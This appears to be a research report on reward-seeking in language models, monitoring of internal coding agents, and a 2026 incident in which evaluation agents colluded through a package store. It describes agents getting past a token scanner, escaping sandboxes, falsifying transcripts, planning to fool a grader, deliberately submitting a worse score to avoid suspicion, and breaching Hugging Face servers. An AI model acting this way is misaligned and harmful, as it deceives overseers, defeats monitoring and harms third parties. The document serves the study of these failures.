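These counts don't show why models cheat. A model may have no notion of a grader and have learned a trick that works. Meinke (2026), in *Alex Meinke's Shortform*, separates reward hacking from *reward-seeking*, in which a model reasons about what would earn a high reward and acts accordingly. An agent that learned to spin in circles for points in an old boat-racing game was reward hacking, but it had no concept of reward. A coding model that considers faking its test results, but decides not to because a grader would probably notice, is reward-seeking without hacking, and on that task it behaves exactly as its developers want.

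Højmark and colleagues, from Apollo Research and OpenAI, found a way to tell such a model from one that wants to do the task. They change what the model believes about its grader and see whether its behaviour changes too:

1. They write a description of an invented world in which the grader rewards one coding style and another authority prefers the opposite. The styles have no right answer, such as single or double quotation marks.
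2. A language model turns each authority's side of the description into about 4,600 documents, including fake news articles, memos and academic papers. These describe what the authorities prefer and never how AI models behave, so that the model has no behaviour to copy.
3. They train one copy of the model on these documents and another copy on documents with the two preferences swapped.
4. They give both copies ordinary coding tasks and compare the styles.

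The other authority is the users, OpenAI's leadership or, as a control, a fictional EU law. An earlier version of the test used only one authority and failed. In one case, a model trained to please OpenAI's leadership learned that EU law required a certain style and adopted it, reasoning that the leadership would want to obey the law. Putting the grader in direct conflict with the other authority rules out this explanation for a model's choice.

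Let $R(G_f, D_{\neg f})$ be the share of outputs that use style $f$ when the grader $G$ prefers it and the other authority $D$ prefers the opposite. The gap is

$$R(G_f, D_{\neg f}) - R(G_{\neg f}, D_f)$$

A positive gap means that the model sides with the grader. Højmark and colleagues mostly report the gap in log-odds, because a rate close to 0% or 100% can't move much further toward that limit.

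The test covered several versions of o3 saved during an RL run without safety training. Averaged over 14 coding evaluations, the gap in the grader's favour tended to grow as training continued. The gaps between other authorities, such as users and leadership, changed comparatively little, so RL had apparently not made the model more obedient in general.

A further test examined honesty instead of coding style. The model promised a supervisor not to use a restricted tool, but couldn't complete its task without that tool. One set of documents said that the grader rewards finishing the task while OpenAI's leadership wants honesty, and the other set said the reverse.

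| Version of o3 | Broke its promise when it believed the grader rewards completion | Broke its promise when it believed the grader rewards honesty | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early in the RL run | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late in the RL run | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The belief that the grader rewards completion multiplied the odds of a broken promise by about 2 early in training and by 68 late in training. The late model had already broken its promise at close to the 87% rate before it read any documents. Nearly all of the change therefore came from learning that the grader rewards honesty, as one would expect if the model had already assumed that graders reward finished work.

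The early figures are harder to interpret. Both sets of documents lowered the rate of broken promises well below its starting level, probably because the documents mention honesty so often.

To check the method, Højmark and colleagues trained three copies of gpt-oss-120b, an OpenAI model with public weights. They trained one to please the grader, one to please users and one to please OpenAI's leadership. On short programming tasks, the method correctly identified the authority each copy had been trained to please. They also tested a version that Redwood Research had trained to hack its rewards, and the average gap in the grader's favour rose from 33 to 86 points. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, a shorter account by the same team, adds that the gap changed far less for a second reward hacker, based on the Chinese model Kimi K2.5. Redwood had already judged that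 reward hacking was less deeply ingrained in this model.

The measurement applies only to the kinds of task in the test, and the strength of the trend varied between them. The models tested had also not yet received OpenAI's safety training. In December, vigji (2026) tried to repeat the result on Olmo 3, an open model whose developers published versions from before and after RL, but did not find the effect (*Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*). This is evidence that RL on tasks with checkable answers does not always produce reward-seeking, though one course project on a different model can't overturn the o3 result.

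### Why training might favour attention to the grader

If reward-seeking does grow in some RL runs, developers need to know which features of training cause it. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by van der Weij and colleagues at Apollo, OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, introduces *Trait Selection Decomposition*, a framework for quantifying which training pressures make a trait more or less common. The team checked the framework on several RL set-ups. It predicts that, for a fixed amount of compute, more varied training favours strategies that work in many environments, such as seeking reward.

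*Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) approaches the same question with the Price equation, which comes from evolutionary biology. The equation splits the change in the average level of a trait into two parts:

$$\Delta \bar{z} = \frac{\mathrm{Cov}(w, z)}{\bar{w}} + \frac{\mathrm{E}[w\,\Delta z]}{\bar{w}}$$

Here $z$ is the level of the trait in each run and $w$ is how strongly selection favours that run. The first part, selection, is positive if runs with the trait do better than average. The second part, transmission, covers changes in the trait as it passes to the next generation.

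Suppose a model reasons about its grader in 10% of runs, and passes 60% of those runs but 50% of the others. Suppose each run influences the next version of the model in proportion to its reward, which is simpler than real RL. The average reward is 0.51, so the share of runs with grader reasoning rises to $0.06/0.51$, or 11.8%. If the pass rates stayed the same, the share would reach about 81% after 20 rounds. This could happen without any false passes, because the reasoning might help the model notice what a task requires.

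*Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* followed features inside a model over 20 steps of RL on school mathematics problems. The paper's equation accurately tracked how the features changed. A feature's initial correlation with reward was associated with the direction of its change, but the size of the change varied between features. The experiment supports the equation's account of these changes but does not concern graders.

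*Physics of RL*, a toy model from March 2026, illustrates why the variety of training environments might matter. Training reinforces a narrow trick only in the environment where it works, but it can reinforce reward-seeking (working out what the grader rewards) in every environment. In the model, reward-seeking can prevail even if it is very unlikely at the start, provided that the environments are varied enough. When its initial probability and the variety of environments are plotted on logarithmic scales, a nearly straight line separates the cases where reward-seeking prevails from those where it doesn't.

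Developers often add varied tasks so that a model can't rely on the quirks of any one of them. If the prediction is right, this variety could replace many small tricks with one general habit that is harder to detect. There is still little evidence from full-scale training, and the failed replication on Olmo 3 is a reason for caution.

### The case for harder graders

Some researchers and developers want to focus on hardening graders until tampering gains a model nothing. Others expect some graders to remain exploitable, so they want to focus on changing what models learn from training. Many work on both. Anthropic, for example, blamed its 2026 incidents on a failure of operational security and on its models' motivated reasoning and willingness to do harm for the sake of a narrow task.

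One argument for hardening is that RL cannot reinforce tampering that earns no reward, whatever the model's motives. Anthropic's experiment with hackable environments supports hardening indirectly, since it suggests that removing such environments would remove at least one cause of tampering. UK AISI's misconfigured task is direct evidence that a boundary can stop a model that tries hard to cross it. METR's attempts to instruct o3 not to cheat are evidence that instructions may fail where a boundary would not.

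Hardening the grader also protects the accuracy of scores. Changing a model's motives cannot guarantee accuracy, because an honest model may still write an incorrect program that passes a broken test.

But engineers have to find a grader's weaknesses before they can fix them. METR's testers designed their tasks to resist cheating and tried them on both people and models, yet o3 still found ways to cheat. A grader that is harder to cheat may also leave the model's motive for cheating unchanged. Meinke's coding model behaves well only because it expects to be caught if it doesn't. Højmark and colleagues worry that such a model will behave differently where nobody is grading it, or where the grader can no longer affect it.

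That objection matters a great deal for the safety of deployed models and less for the integrity of a grader. Scores are nearly as reliable when a model refrains from tampering to avoid the consequences as when it refrains on principle. But the labs that train these models also deploy them, and sometimes have them work on the graders, so the reason a model refrains still matters.

### The case for changing what models learn

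In *inoculation prompting*, developers change what a model learns by telling it during training that a shortcut is permitted. A model rewarded for taking a forbidden shortcut learns that breaking the rules earns rewards. If its instructions allow the shortcut, the same reward is less likely to teach it to deceive. The developers leave out the permission when they deploy the model, and hope that it no longer takes the shortcut.

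MacDiarmid and colleagues' study is among the best evidence for inoculation prompting, because it concerns Anthropic's production environments. Højmark and colleagues cite it and work by two other groups as evidence that the method can partly reduce the spread of bad behaviour. They also cite later work by Dubiński and colleagues, who found that the method can still lead models to generalise in unwanted ways.

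Inoculation prompting does not fix the grader, which still passes work that should fail. A model that takes permitted shortcuts during training also gets less practice at the real task. A developer would therefore want to fix the known flaws in the grader and use inoculation prompting for those that nobody has found yet.

Redwood Research's *Fail safe(r) at alignment by channeling reward-hacking into a "spillway" motivation* starts from the assumption that flawed training may produce some bad motive, and tentatively proposes that developers choose a relatively harmless one in advance. The chosen motive would work like a dam's spillway. If reward hacking occurred, the model would generalise towards a limited wish for reward instead of a lasting wish for power. The drawback for grader security is that a model with this wish for reward might still tamper with the reward system.

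*Reducing Reward Hacking by Localizing Bad Behavior Instead of Penalizing It* (Hu, Ward and colleagues, 2026) tests a method called GRAFT, which adds a small set of extra weights to the model. When a monitor detects a hack during training, GRAFT confines the resulting update to those weights, and the developers delete them at the end. The model can still learn from its other runs.

In experiments by Hu and colleagues, deleting the extra weights could prevent hacks that the monitor had never been able to detect. A likely reason is that detected and undetected hacks share some of what the model learns, so both come to depend on these weights. The experiments used only small models and simple monitors. In a large model, a subtle hack might have less in common with an obvious one.

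Højmark and colleagues stress another weakness of changing what training teaches. A model that correctly predicts what graders want will pass training designed to make it honest. It may revise its beliefs about what earns reward in that setting but keep the habit of working out what earns reward. Such a model would look the same as an honest one in a grader's log.

### Penalties and hidden cheating

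The easiest way to discourage cheating is to run a monitor during training and subtract reward when the monitor catches it. METR warned in 2025 that this would also reward models for cheating in ways the monitor can't see. *Reward Optimization Favors Undetected Violations and Motivated Reasoning* (Baum, 2026) analyses the incentives behind that warning.

Suppose that a pass earns 1 and that being caught costs 2. Honest work passes half the time, and cheating passes 90% of the time. If the monitor catches a cheat with probability $d$, the cheat's expected reward is $0.9 - 2d$, so cheating pays whenever $d$ is below 0.2. The detection rate depends on how the model cheats:

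| Approach | Chance of passing | Chance of being caught | Expected reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest work | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Open cheating | 0.9 | 0.6 | −0.3 |
| Hidden cheating | 0.9 | 0.05 | 0.8 |

The numbers are invented, but the pattern does not depend on them. The penalty makes open cheating a bad choice and leaves hidden cheating as the best one. Baum concludes that reward optimisation can teach a model to treat safety rules as obstacles, and that more training can make it better at evading the monitor. A better monitor helps, but developers must still keep it ahead of the model's attempts to evade it, and they might not be able to tolerate even one failure.

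METR cites OpenAI's finding that training models not to exploit a task sometimes led them to cheat in cleverer ways that were harder for the monitor to detect. Hu and colleagues cite further work in which models learned hacks too subtle for a judge to detect or tricked the judge by impersonating it.

Models can also conceal cheating outside such experiments. Højmark and colleagues describe a case from Anthropic's report on Claude Mythos. The model gained unauthorised access to the correct labels for a task, then submitted a deliberately worse solution because a perfect score "would look suspicious if anyone checks". A search for suspiciously high results, like METR's, could have missed this false score. The case does not prove that penalties taught the model to hide its cheating.

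OpenAI reports that in a test that tempts the model to falsify a log, o3 did so in 95.2% of runs near the end of the RL stage and in 0.7% after the rest of its training. Over the same period, the share of runs in which it reasoned about graders or oversight fell from 54.9% to 2.7%. OpenAI says the model may have learned to behave well for good reasons, or may have stopped writing such reasoning down. On an impossible coding task, the share fell only from 62.1% to 58.3%, so the training had not removed the habit everywhere.

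METR's solution is to patch the grader, rather than punish the model, when the monitor detects a hack. If 100 runs exploit the same hole and the monitor catches 60, punishing those 60 still leaves 40 false passes, and training reinforces whatever helped those 40 runs escape notice. Patching the grader closes the hole for every future run, including those the monitor would have missed, so the model no longer gains anything by hiding the exploit.

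Patching still exerts some selection pressure. An exploit that no run uses openly will survive every round of repairs, so the remaining holes will tend to be the hardest to notice. This selection is slower and weaker than the pressure from a penalty, because it depends on which holes exist and not on how well the model conceals them. Patching also takes more work than an automatic penalty, because an engineer has to understand each hack before repairing the grader.

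Another response is to keep some measurements out of training. If a developer never turns a monitor's verdict into reward, training does not directly reward the model for evading the monitor. Anthropic's researchers have looked for signs of grader awareness in their models' internal activity. According to Højmark and colleagues, a monitor that reads this activity found signs of grader awareness in about 5% of sampled RL runs of Claude Opus 4.8, even where the prompt did not mention grading and the model wrote nothing about it. In Claude Fable 5, suppressing the internal representation of the grader changed the model's behaviour and lowered its reward in training, which is evidence that the model was using that representation. OpenAI cautions that training a model against such detectors could teach it to avoid them, so they are most useful to developers who do not train on them.

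The contrastive test is also harder to game than a direct question. When Højmark and colleagues told models what a grader wanted, some recognised the set-up as a test and gave the answer they thought the testers preferred. Beliefs from training are less likely to make a model suspect a test, although a capable model might one day notice those too.

A drop in visible cheating is therefore hard to interpret. *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems* (Cawley, December 2026) covered a report that the newest models from OpenAI and Anthropic are far less likely to cheat on complex tasks. Eighteen months earlier, METR had written that if blatant reward hacking disappeared, evaluators would need to look more carefully to be sure developers had solved the problem. Running the contrastive test on the new models, or examining their internal activity, could help distinguish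 honest work from cheating that monitors no longer catch.

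## Agents at work inside the labs that train them, 2025 to mid-2026

The agents in METR's and UK AISI's tests had no legitimate reason to change how they were scored, but an agent that a lab uses as a programmer may need to change scoring code. If an engineer asks it to repair a test runner, it needs permission to edit that code and crosses no boundary by doing so. The lab then has to worry about how the agent uses access it was meant to have.

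### How much of the work agents do

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that, as of May 2026, Claude wrote more than 80% of the code merged into the company's codebase, up from the low single digits before February 2025. The typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, though Anthropic warns that counting lines almost certainly overstates the gain. In a March 2026 poll of 130 research staff, the median respondent estimated that they produced about four times as much with the model Mythos Preview as they would have without AI. Anthropic thought the true figure was somewhat lower.

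Faster individual work has not sped up research by the same amount. Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026) reported that, as of August 2026, Anthropic did not yet believe its AI research was moving twice as fast as it would without AI.

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that in mid-August the company's research organisation used 3.1 eight-hour days of agent work for every day of human work. Before June, agents had run for less time in total than people worked. Use is concentrated. According to OpenAI's *How agents are transforming work* (2026), the heaviest 1% of the company's daily users each run more than 60 hours of agent work a day, the equivalent of two and a half agents running around the clock.

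People still guide much of the agents' work. Over half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours needed at least one human intervention. In November, *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reported newer OpenAI figures. Agents finished 46% of two-to-four-hour research tasks without help and succeeded at 79% of checks on training runs, but failed 75% of complex coding tasks on the software that runs trained models.

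Success rates like these can depend on graders too. OpenAI used an agent to classify the outcomes in its September figures, and Anthropic uses a Claude judge to decide whether a coding session succeeded. If such a grader counts failures as successes, the lab will overestimate how much it can safely delegate.

### Access that comes with the job

A routine upgrade at Anthropic began crashing tens of thousands of training jobs. An engineer gave Claude some text about the problem and access to the cluster, with little other instruction. Claude worked through the running jobs, tested one setting at a time and found the debugging option that caused the crashes. It confirmed a fix in about two hours. Anthropic would normally have expected the work to take two to three days.

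This is a good use of an agent, and it would have been impossible without broad access. Anthropic does not say whether that access included graders. But a training job's settings commonly determine which grader it calls, how long the tests may run and where the scores go, so anyone who can repair those settings can usually also damage them. OpenAI staff also report that agents are very good at troubleshooting research infrastructure. Attendance fell at the help sessions that several teams held for researchers, and one team stopped holding them.

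Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in February, analyses the risk that a model with powerful access inside an organisation will commit sabotage, for example by planting hidden weaknesses in code or poisoning the data used to train later models. Anthropic was already using Claude Opus 4.6 widely for research, model training, security and safeguards, in some settings without a human operator. It rated the risk of sabotage "very low but not negligible". It based this rating partly on monitoring and security controls, and partly on its finding that the model had no consistent dangerous goals.

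The analysis also covers innocent mistakes in high-stakes situations. In August 2026, Anthropic disclosed that an employee had given an agent an open-ended task on a cluster with very sensitive resources. The company was neither logging nor automatically monitoring that employee's use of AI. Old instructions led the agent to start more agents with their permission checks switched off, and jobs on the cluster were deleted. The agents had not broken in anywhere. Anthropic has since been building controls to stop employees from accidentally running agents with weaker safeguards.

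### What carries over from the control of employees

Ordinary companies face *insider risk*, the chance that someone with legitimate access will misuse it or make a damaging mistake. They can't keep insiders out, so they arrange the work to limit what one person can do alone.

*Separation of duties* gives the steps of a sensitive task to different people. The clerk who enters a payment cannot also approve it. *Two-person review* requires a second person to check a change before it takes effect, and software companies often enforce this with *protected branches*, official versions of the code that reject unapproved changes. *Short-lived credentials* expire after minutes or hours, which limits how long a thief can use a stolen one. Each of these has an obvious use around a grader:

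| Control | Use around a grader | Where agents strain it |
|---|---|---|
| Separate duties | The agent that writes a solution cannot edit the tests or the answer key | One employee may direct the agents on both sides |
| Two-person review | Someone else approves each change to the grader | Agents write code faster than people can read it |
| Short-lived credentials | Access to a training job ends when the repair does | An agent can do a lot in an hour, and one that works for days needs renewals |
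| Protected branches | Only approved code becomes the official grader | The rule does not cover changes made directly on a running cluster |

Protected branches carry over best from people to agents, because a program enforces the approval rule in the same way whoever wrote the change. But the protection depends on someone reviewing the change before approving it. If one employee's agent proposes a change and another employee's agent approves it, the log lists two names and the rule is satisfied, even if neither employee has looked at the change.

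In some places, people can no longer realistically read every code change. Anthropic says that human review has become a bottleneck, and an automated Claude reviewer now reads proposed changes before they merge. In a retrospective test, reviewing every change this way would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past incidents on claude.ai, the company's public website. This is useful because skilled engineers had missed those bugs, but about two thirds would still have got through. The bugs were presumably honest mistakes, and a change written to look harmless could be harder to spot.

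Another weakness of using a second model as the second person is that it may miss the same harmful changes as the first. Suppose each reviewer misses 10% of harmful changes. If their mistakes are independent, only 1% get past both. If the reviewers are copies of the same model and miss the same changes, 10% still get through. Two different models will probably fall somewhere in between, as will two people who trained at the same company. A lab can measure this by planting known faults and counting how many both reviewers miss.

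Least privilege is the hardest control to carry over. The simplest way to run a coding agent is under the account of the employee who started it, which lets the agent do whatever the employee can do, even though it may need only a small part of that access. If the employee starts a thousand agents, they all have the same full access. Suppose each agent completes ten tasks a day and takes a harmful step in one task out of 10,000. That rate would be excellent for a single assistant, but the thousand agents together would average one harmful step a day.

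Shared accounts also make the audit log ambiguous. When an entry records that an employee changed a grader's time limit, nobody can tell from it which of the employee's agents made the change, or whether the employee made it by hand. Labs could fix this by giving every agent its own identity, tied to one task and one responsible person, with permissions that expire when the task ends. DeepSeek's separate accounts for the agents that build training environments are a step in this direction. But somebody has to decide which permissions each task needs, and for an open-ended repair nobody may know in advance, so an engineer with thousands of crashed jobs will be tempted to grant all of them.

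Some protections against human insiders hardly apply to agents. Employees know they could lose their jobs or go to prison, and many would refuse to join a colleague's fraud. A lab cannot count on an agent to be deterred by punishment or to refuse to collude, particularly if RL has rewarded it for finishing tasks by any available route.

Labs have powers over agents that employers don't have over staff. They can record everything an agent reads and does, often including its reasoning. They can also rerun a task to see whether the agent misbehaves again, and withdraw a model from every job at once. OpenAI used all three powers in 2026.

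### OpenAI's monitoring of internal coding agents

In March 2026, OpenAI said it was monitoring 99.9% of its internal coding traffic for signs of *misalignment*, meaning behaviour that departs from what the user or the company intends. The monitor was a language model, GPT-5.4 Thinking, which received the full record of each session, including what the agent saw, its tool calls and its chain of thought. The system sent the more serious cases to people for review within 30 minutes.

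The monitor found agents disguising commands to get past controls, calling other copies of themselves to avoid restrictions, and trying to upload files to the public internet. OpenAI had not detected real cases of sabotage, scheming (pursuing hidden goals) or sandbagging (deliberately underperforming). It concluded that its models could too readily work around restrictions when pursuing a user's goal, especially if the request unintentionally encouraged it.

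In one case, an automated program kept asking an agent for the time. After hundreds of requests, the agent began to reply with instructions of its own, including one to delete login keys. OpenAI thought this looked more like extreme confusion than a serious attack, but the instructions could still do harm if the program reading the replies followed them.

Coverage of 99.9% is high, but the missing 0.1% came mainly from custom or local set-ups, where ordinary safeguards may also be missing. Anthropic's deleted jobs are an example of what can happen in such a gap.

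The 30-minute delay limits what the monitor can prevent, since an agent that acts every ten seconds can take 180 actions in that time. Later review is good enough for a false evaluation score, which the lab can throw out. It is less useful if the agent has altered a grader that thousands of training runs use, and useless if a file has already reached the public internet.

False alarms also constrain monitoring. Suppose employees run 100,000 agent sessions a day, 100 of which contain serious misbehaviour. A monitor that catches 90% of the bad sessions and wrongly flags 1% of the others will send reviewers 90 real cases and 999 false ones each day, or about 45 cases an hour. OpenAI has not published the figures needed to make this calculation for its own monitor. It did report that the monitor flagged every case employees had independently noticed, and others. That is a fairly easy test, because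 misbehaviour that a busy employee notices is probably not the hardest kind to catch.

### The long-running model

OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (July 20, 2026) describes how a model trained to work alone for very long periods behaved when a limited number of staff used it. The same model had disproved Erdős's unit distance conjecture in May. Earlier models usually stopped and returned to the user when they reached the limits of a sandbox, but this one often kept trying.

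In one session, the user asked the model to solve a problem. The model noticed that other systems had submitted successful solutions, which were private, and tried to recover them from the evaluation backend. A scanner detected an access token and blocked the first attempt. The model then found a way to get the token past the scanner, and stated that purpose both to the user and in its reasoning.

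A set of reference answers was at risk, and the scanner that checked individual actions failed to protect it. OpenAI does not say whether the model obtained any of the solutions. As far as the account shows, the model sought them only to complete its task, much like OpenAI's library-copying agent. Its openness is mildly reassuring, because anyone who read the whole session could see what it was doing, although the scanner could not.

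Another session shows how an agent may misjudge whose instructions to follow. The model was working on a public contest to train a small language model in as few steps as possible, and found a real improvement. Its user had told it to post results only to Slack, the company's internal chat, but the contest's instructions were to publish on GitHub, a public code-sharing site. The model followed the contest's instructions, spent an hour finding a weakness in its sandbox, and published.

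This time the sandbox's network boundary failed, and an internal result became public. OpenAI quickly withdrew the entry, but other participants had already seen it, and six later record-setting entries cited it. A new employee might also be unsure which instructions to follow, but few would conclude that they should break through the company's network controls to obey a contest's rules.

OpenAI paused internal access to the model and made four changes before restoring it:

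- It built new evaluations from the failures it had seen.
- It trained the model to remember instructions better over long sessions, because its models had been getting worse at this as sessions grew longer.
- It added a monitor that follows a whole session and can pause it and alert the user.
- It gave users a better view of what the model had done and of the monitor's interventions.

The third change addresses the scanner's weakness most directly. Reading a file, obtaining a token and contacting a server may each be acceptable even when the sequence amounts to stealing an answer. Pausing also limits the number of attempts. An agent can learn something about what the scanner looks for from each refusal, just as it can learn about a hidden test from each score. A model that can work for days can collect many refusals. But the user decides whether a paused session continues, and a user who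 wants the result has a reason to treat the alarm as false.

To test the new safeguards, OpenAI replayed a small set of the tasks on which the model had misbehaved. The safeguards caught considerably more misbehavior than before, and OpenAI judged everything they missed to be low-severity. In one missed case, the model noticed that something it had been using was gone and began exploring other machines without a good reason. It connected to machines that belonged to its user, then tried to connect to other employees' machines, but permissions blocked it. Such permissions don't stop an agent with an employee's access from exploring that employee's own machines.

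The replay is modest evidence that the safeguards work, because OpenAI had designed them with these failures in mind and the test could not show how well they would catch new kinds. Access had been restored several weeks before OpenAI published its account, and OpenAI had seen no serious circumvention in that time. This is better evidence, though it depends on the monitor detecting any circumvention.

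Zvi Mowshowitz, who blogs as thezvi, praised OpenAI for pausing access and publishing the account, but objected to the return of a model that was still inclined to get around its restrictions. He argued that a company would dismiss an employee who kept doing this rather than just watch them more closely. He also doubted that forgotten instructions were the real problem. The scanner case supports him, since the model explained how it was getting around the control and so had not forgotten it.

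OpenAI answers that limited use reveals failures that tests miss, and that it used these failures in training and to improve its tests. Whether that is enough depends on how the model changed. If the model now makes fewer attempts, the fix partly addressed the cause. If it makes as many but the monitor catches more of them, OpenAI will have to keep improving the monitor as its models improve. The replay results measure only detection, and OpenAI has not published the number of attempts before and after the fix, so it is unclear which happened.

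### Monitors are graders too

A monitor takes the record of an agent's work and returns a verdict, so it is a grader even if nobody trains on the verdict. An *approval model*, which allows or blocks an agent's action before it happens, is also a grader. The instructions, alarm thresholds, logs and credentials of both need the same protection as a test runner's.

Monitors can also fail in the same two ways. An agent games a monitor by acting so that the monitor, though intact, detects nothing wrong, as the long-running model did with the scanner. It tampers with a monitor by switching it off, changing its threshold or editing the record the monitor reads. A monitor that reads transcripts is exposed to prompt injection, just as a model judge is. OpenAI's confused agent was addressing its user, but a member of the company's monitoring team acknowledged that agents might one day direct such text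 at the monitor.

In February and March 2026, with Anthropic's agreement, a METR researcher spent three weeks inside the company testing its monitors by playing the part of a misbehaving model. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) says that the researcher disabled or fooled the existing monitors with modest effort. But the monitors did not have access to the researcher's notes and brainstorming. METR believes that with this access, they would have caught the researcher almost immediately. Since current models need to reason in writing to do hard tasks, METR concluded that they would find it very hard to disable or fool the monitors. This conclusion would be weaker if models learned to plan without writing their plans down, or if a monitor lost access to the reasoning.

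The test was part of the evidence for METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), which covered Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. METR concluded that agents inside these companies plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start small "rogue deployments", groups of agents running without human knowledge or permission. It also concluded that the agents could not have made these deployments highly robust against efforts to stop them.

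Many people first objected to OpenAI's monitor because it used GPT-5.4 to watch OpenAI's own models, and a scheming model's copy might decline to report it. The monitoring team agreed that this was a concern and said that several monitors, including older models, checked each session. It still preferred to rely mainly on its strongest model, because the misbehaviour it was seeing came from an obsession with finishing tasks and not from loyalty between models. That is reasonable for the failures found so far, but it would be a poor defence against collusion, the failure such a monitor would be least likely to reveal.

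Claude helps to build safeguards at Anthropic and writes most of the company's merged code, so agents may well be editing software that monitors agents. A lab can allow this and still maintain separation of duties by requiring that a person from another team approve each change, that the monitor run under an account no agent can use, and that its logs go somewhere the monitored agents cannot write. The lab also has to decide what happens when the monitor crashes. Stopping every agent is the safe default, but then a fault in one service halts agents across the company, and engineers under pressure will want a way to switch the rule off.

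The scope of the monitoring matters as much as its strength. OpenAI's 99.9% figure applied to internal coding traffic. In July, agents taking part in an evaluation attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and OpenAI expanded its monitoring afterwards.

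## The OpenAI evaluation incident of May to July 2026

The agents that attacked Hugging Face in July 2026 left their sandboxes through Artifactory, the internal store from which OpenAI's research containers fetched software packages. Other agents had been misusing the store since the spring, during training. OpenAI staff noticed parts of this activity three times before the attack, but the experiments continued.

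### Notes in a package store

On May 8, an agent in training received a spreadsheet task that relied on files in Google Drive. The agent had no internet access, which made the task impossible, though OpenAI had not intended this. The agent kept looking for a workaround and tried to make Artifactory fetch the files. The attempt failed but left a file in Artifactory. OpenAI begins its account with this episode, although the report's table of events lists a file that agents wrote earlier, on April 20.

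Four days later, another agent needed a protein database file that it could not reach. It reasoned that an agent in a different container might have a copy, and left a note in the store asking for it. On May 13 more agents came across such notes and began adding their own. OpenAI had given many containers the same Artifactory credential, so agents could leave files for one another without breaking in. This let agents share what they learned across runs that OpenAI meant to isolate.

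By May 26, agents had found a flaw that let them reach the internet through Artifactory, partly by using information from this improvised message board. On June 26, agents in a hacking evaluation used another flaw to gain administrator rights over the store, and later ran their own commands on it. Agents sent so much traffic through Artifactory that it stopped working late on July 4. OpenAI took it offline the next day and replaced it with a clean copy on July 6, which erased the message board.

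### The ExploitGym tests

OpenAI resumed its hacking evaluations on July 7. The incident centred on one of them, ExploitGym, a public benchmark of 898 tasks. In each task, an agent must break into a target program through a particular vulnerability and retrieve a flag as proof. As usual for its hacking tests, OpenAI had turned off the classifiers that normally stop its models from doing high-risk hacking work.

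Before the incident, no OpenAI model had given a correct answer to any of 198 of the tasks. Some of these are probably impossible, since a vulnerability does not always give an attacker a way to reach the flag. The 198 tasks made up 22% of the test but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on their message board, according to OpenAI. An unsolved task was therefore about 47 times as likely to be discussed there as a solved one.

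OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents in these tests. According to METR, about 95% of the agents involved in the attack ran on an internal research model and about 5% on GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI had trained the internal model to be persistent and to collaborate with other agents, and did not intend to release it.

By 00:06 UTC on July 8, agents had reached the internet through the rebuilt Artifactory. That day another agent found that it could create folders in the store. About seven hours later, after concluding that its task was impossible, it began using folder names to ask other agents for help. Three hours after that, 53 agents had posted 1,188 messages this way. By July 13, about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. These agents, a small minority of those OpenAI had launched, divided up work and handed over projects when a run was about to end.

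### A judge that did not exist

Within an hour of the first message, an agent suggested that anyone could calculate the flags from public information about the benchmark. Another agent later confirmed this by comparing a calculated flag with a real one. The benchmark generates its flags from a secret value, but OpenAI's set-up used the default value, which was public. OpenAI's grader checked only the flag, so the agents could have received full marks by submitting calculated flags.

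The agents held back because they had read in the ExploitGym paper that passing also requires obtaining the flag through the intended vulnerability. They concluded that a model judge would read their transcripts to check this. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) confirms that the company's own version of the grader made no such check. Many agents kept trying to deceive the judge for days after they had found the correct flag.

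Because of this mistaken belief, agents that had seen a calculated flag called themselves "poisoned". They expected the judge to find the flag in their transcripts and fail them. Some warned newcomers not to look at the flag. One agent with a large remaining budget began coordinating the others and sent out hundreds of assignments, most of them about ways to swap the target program for an easier one, alter transcripts or interfere with grading. Some agents falsified small parts of their transcripts.

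The agents also made progress on swapping targets. On July 9 they placed a doctored disk image in Artifactory's cache under the name of a trusted one from CyberGym, a related benchmark. If OpenAI's systems had then started a target from the cache, the agents would have controlled the program they were meant to attack. The cache was compromised, but OpenAI found no evidence that any system ran the doctored image.

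Other agents experimented on the real grader. An agent normally learns nothing about how OpenAI marks its work, because its run ends when it submits. Some agents therefore left programs in their containers that would report to the board when the grader examined the container. Most of these programs failed, but on July 11 one revealed the beginning of the command that starts the grader. The leak was possible because the grader used a container that the agent had controlled. Later agents used the information to prepare more precise experiments, but METR could not determine how the most ambitious one ended.

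An agent that took part gained nothing for itself and risked failing its own task. One agent with a very large budget left hesitated, but others urged it to go ahead. It reasoned: "Our own utility maybe already near zero. Sacrifice rational." Limiting each agent to a single submission restricts what one agent can learn about a grader, but it protects the grader less well against a group, which can pool the results of hundreds of submissions and whose members may be willing to waste their own.

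Earlier ExploitGym scores may also be less reliable than they looked. METR reports that the benchmark's creators consider roughly 30 to 40% of the targets, or about 270 to 360 tasks, impossible to exploit in the intended way. Yet OpenAI's models had failed to produce a correct flag on only 198 tasks. If the estimate is right and applies to OpenAI's version of the test, models had previously passed at least 70 tasks in some other way.

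### The attack on Hugging Face

Early on July 9, agents took over a CyberGym application that a customer of the cloud company Modal was running. The application did not require a login. The agents entered the customer's container, which gave them a machine outside OpenAI from which they could use the internet more freely. They did not breach Modal's own platform.

On July 10 an agent found 14 working Hugging Face credentials in a public dataset and posted them to the board. The next morning, the same agent uploaded a dataset that made a Hugging Face server disclose its own files, including passwords for production systems. That afternoon another agent began running commands on a server. In under 13 hours, agents went from one server process to administrator-level access across several clusters.

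Hugging Face's boundary between user-uploaded datasets and the servers that process them failed. Agents ran code on 41 of these servers, downloaded four private code repositories and took a private 731 MB CyberGym file from a user's account, but none of this improved their scores.

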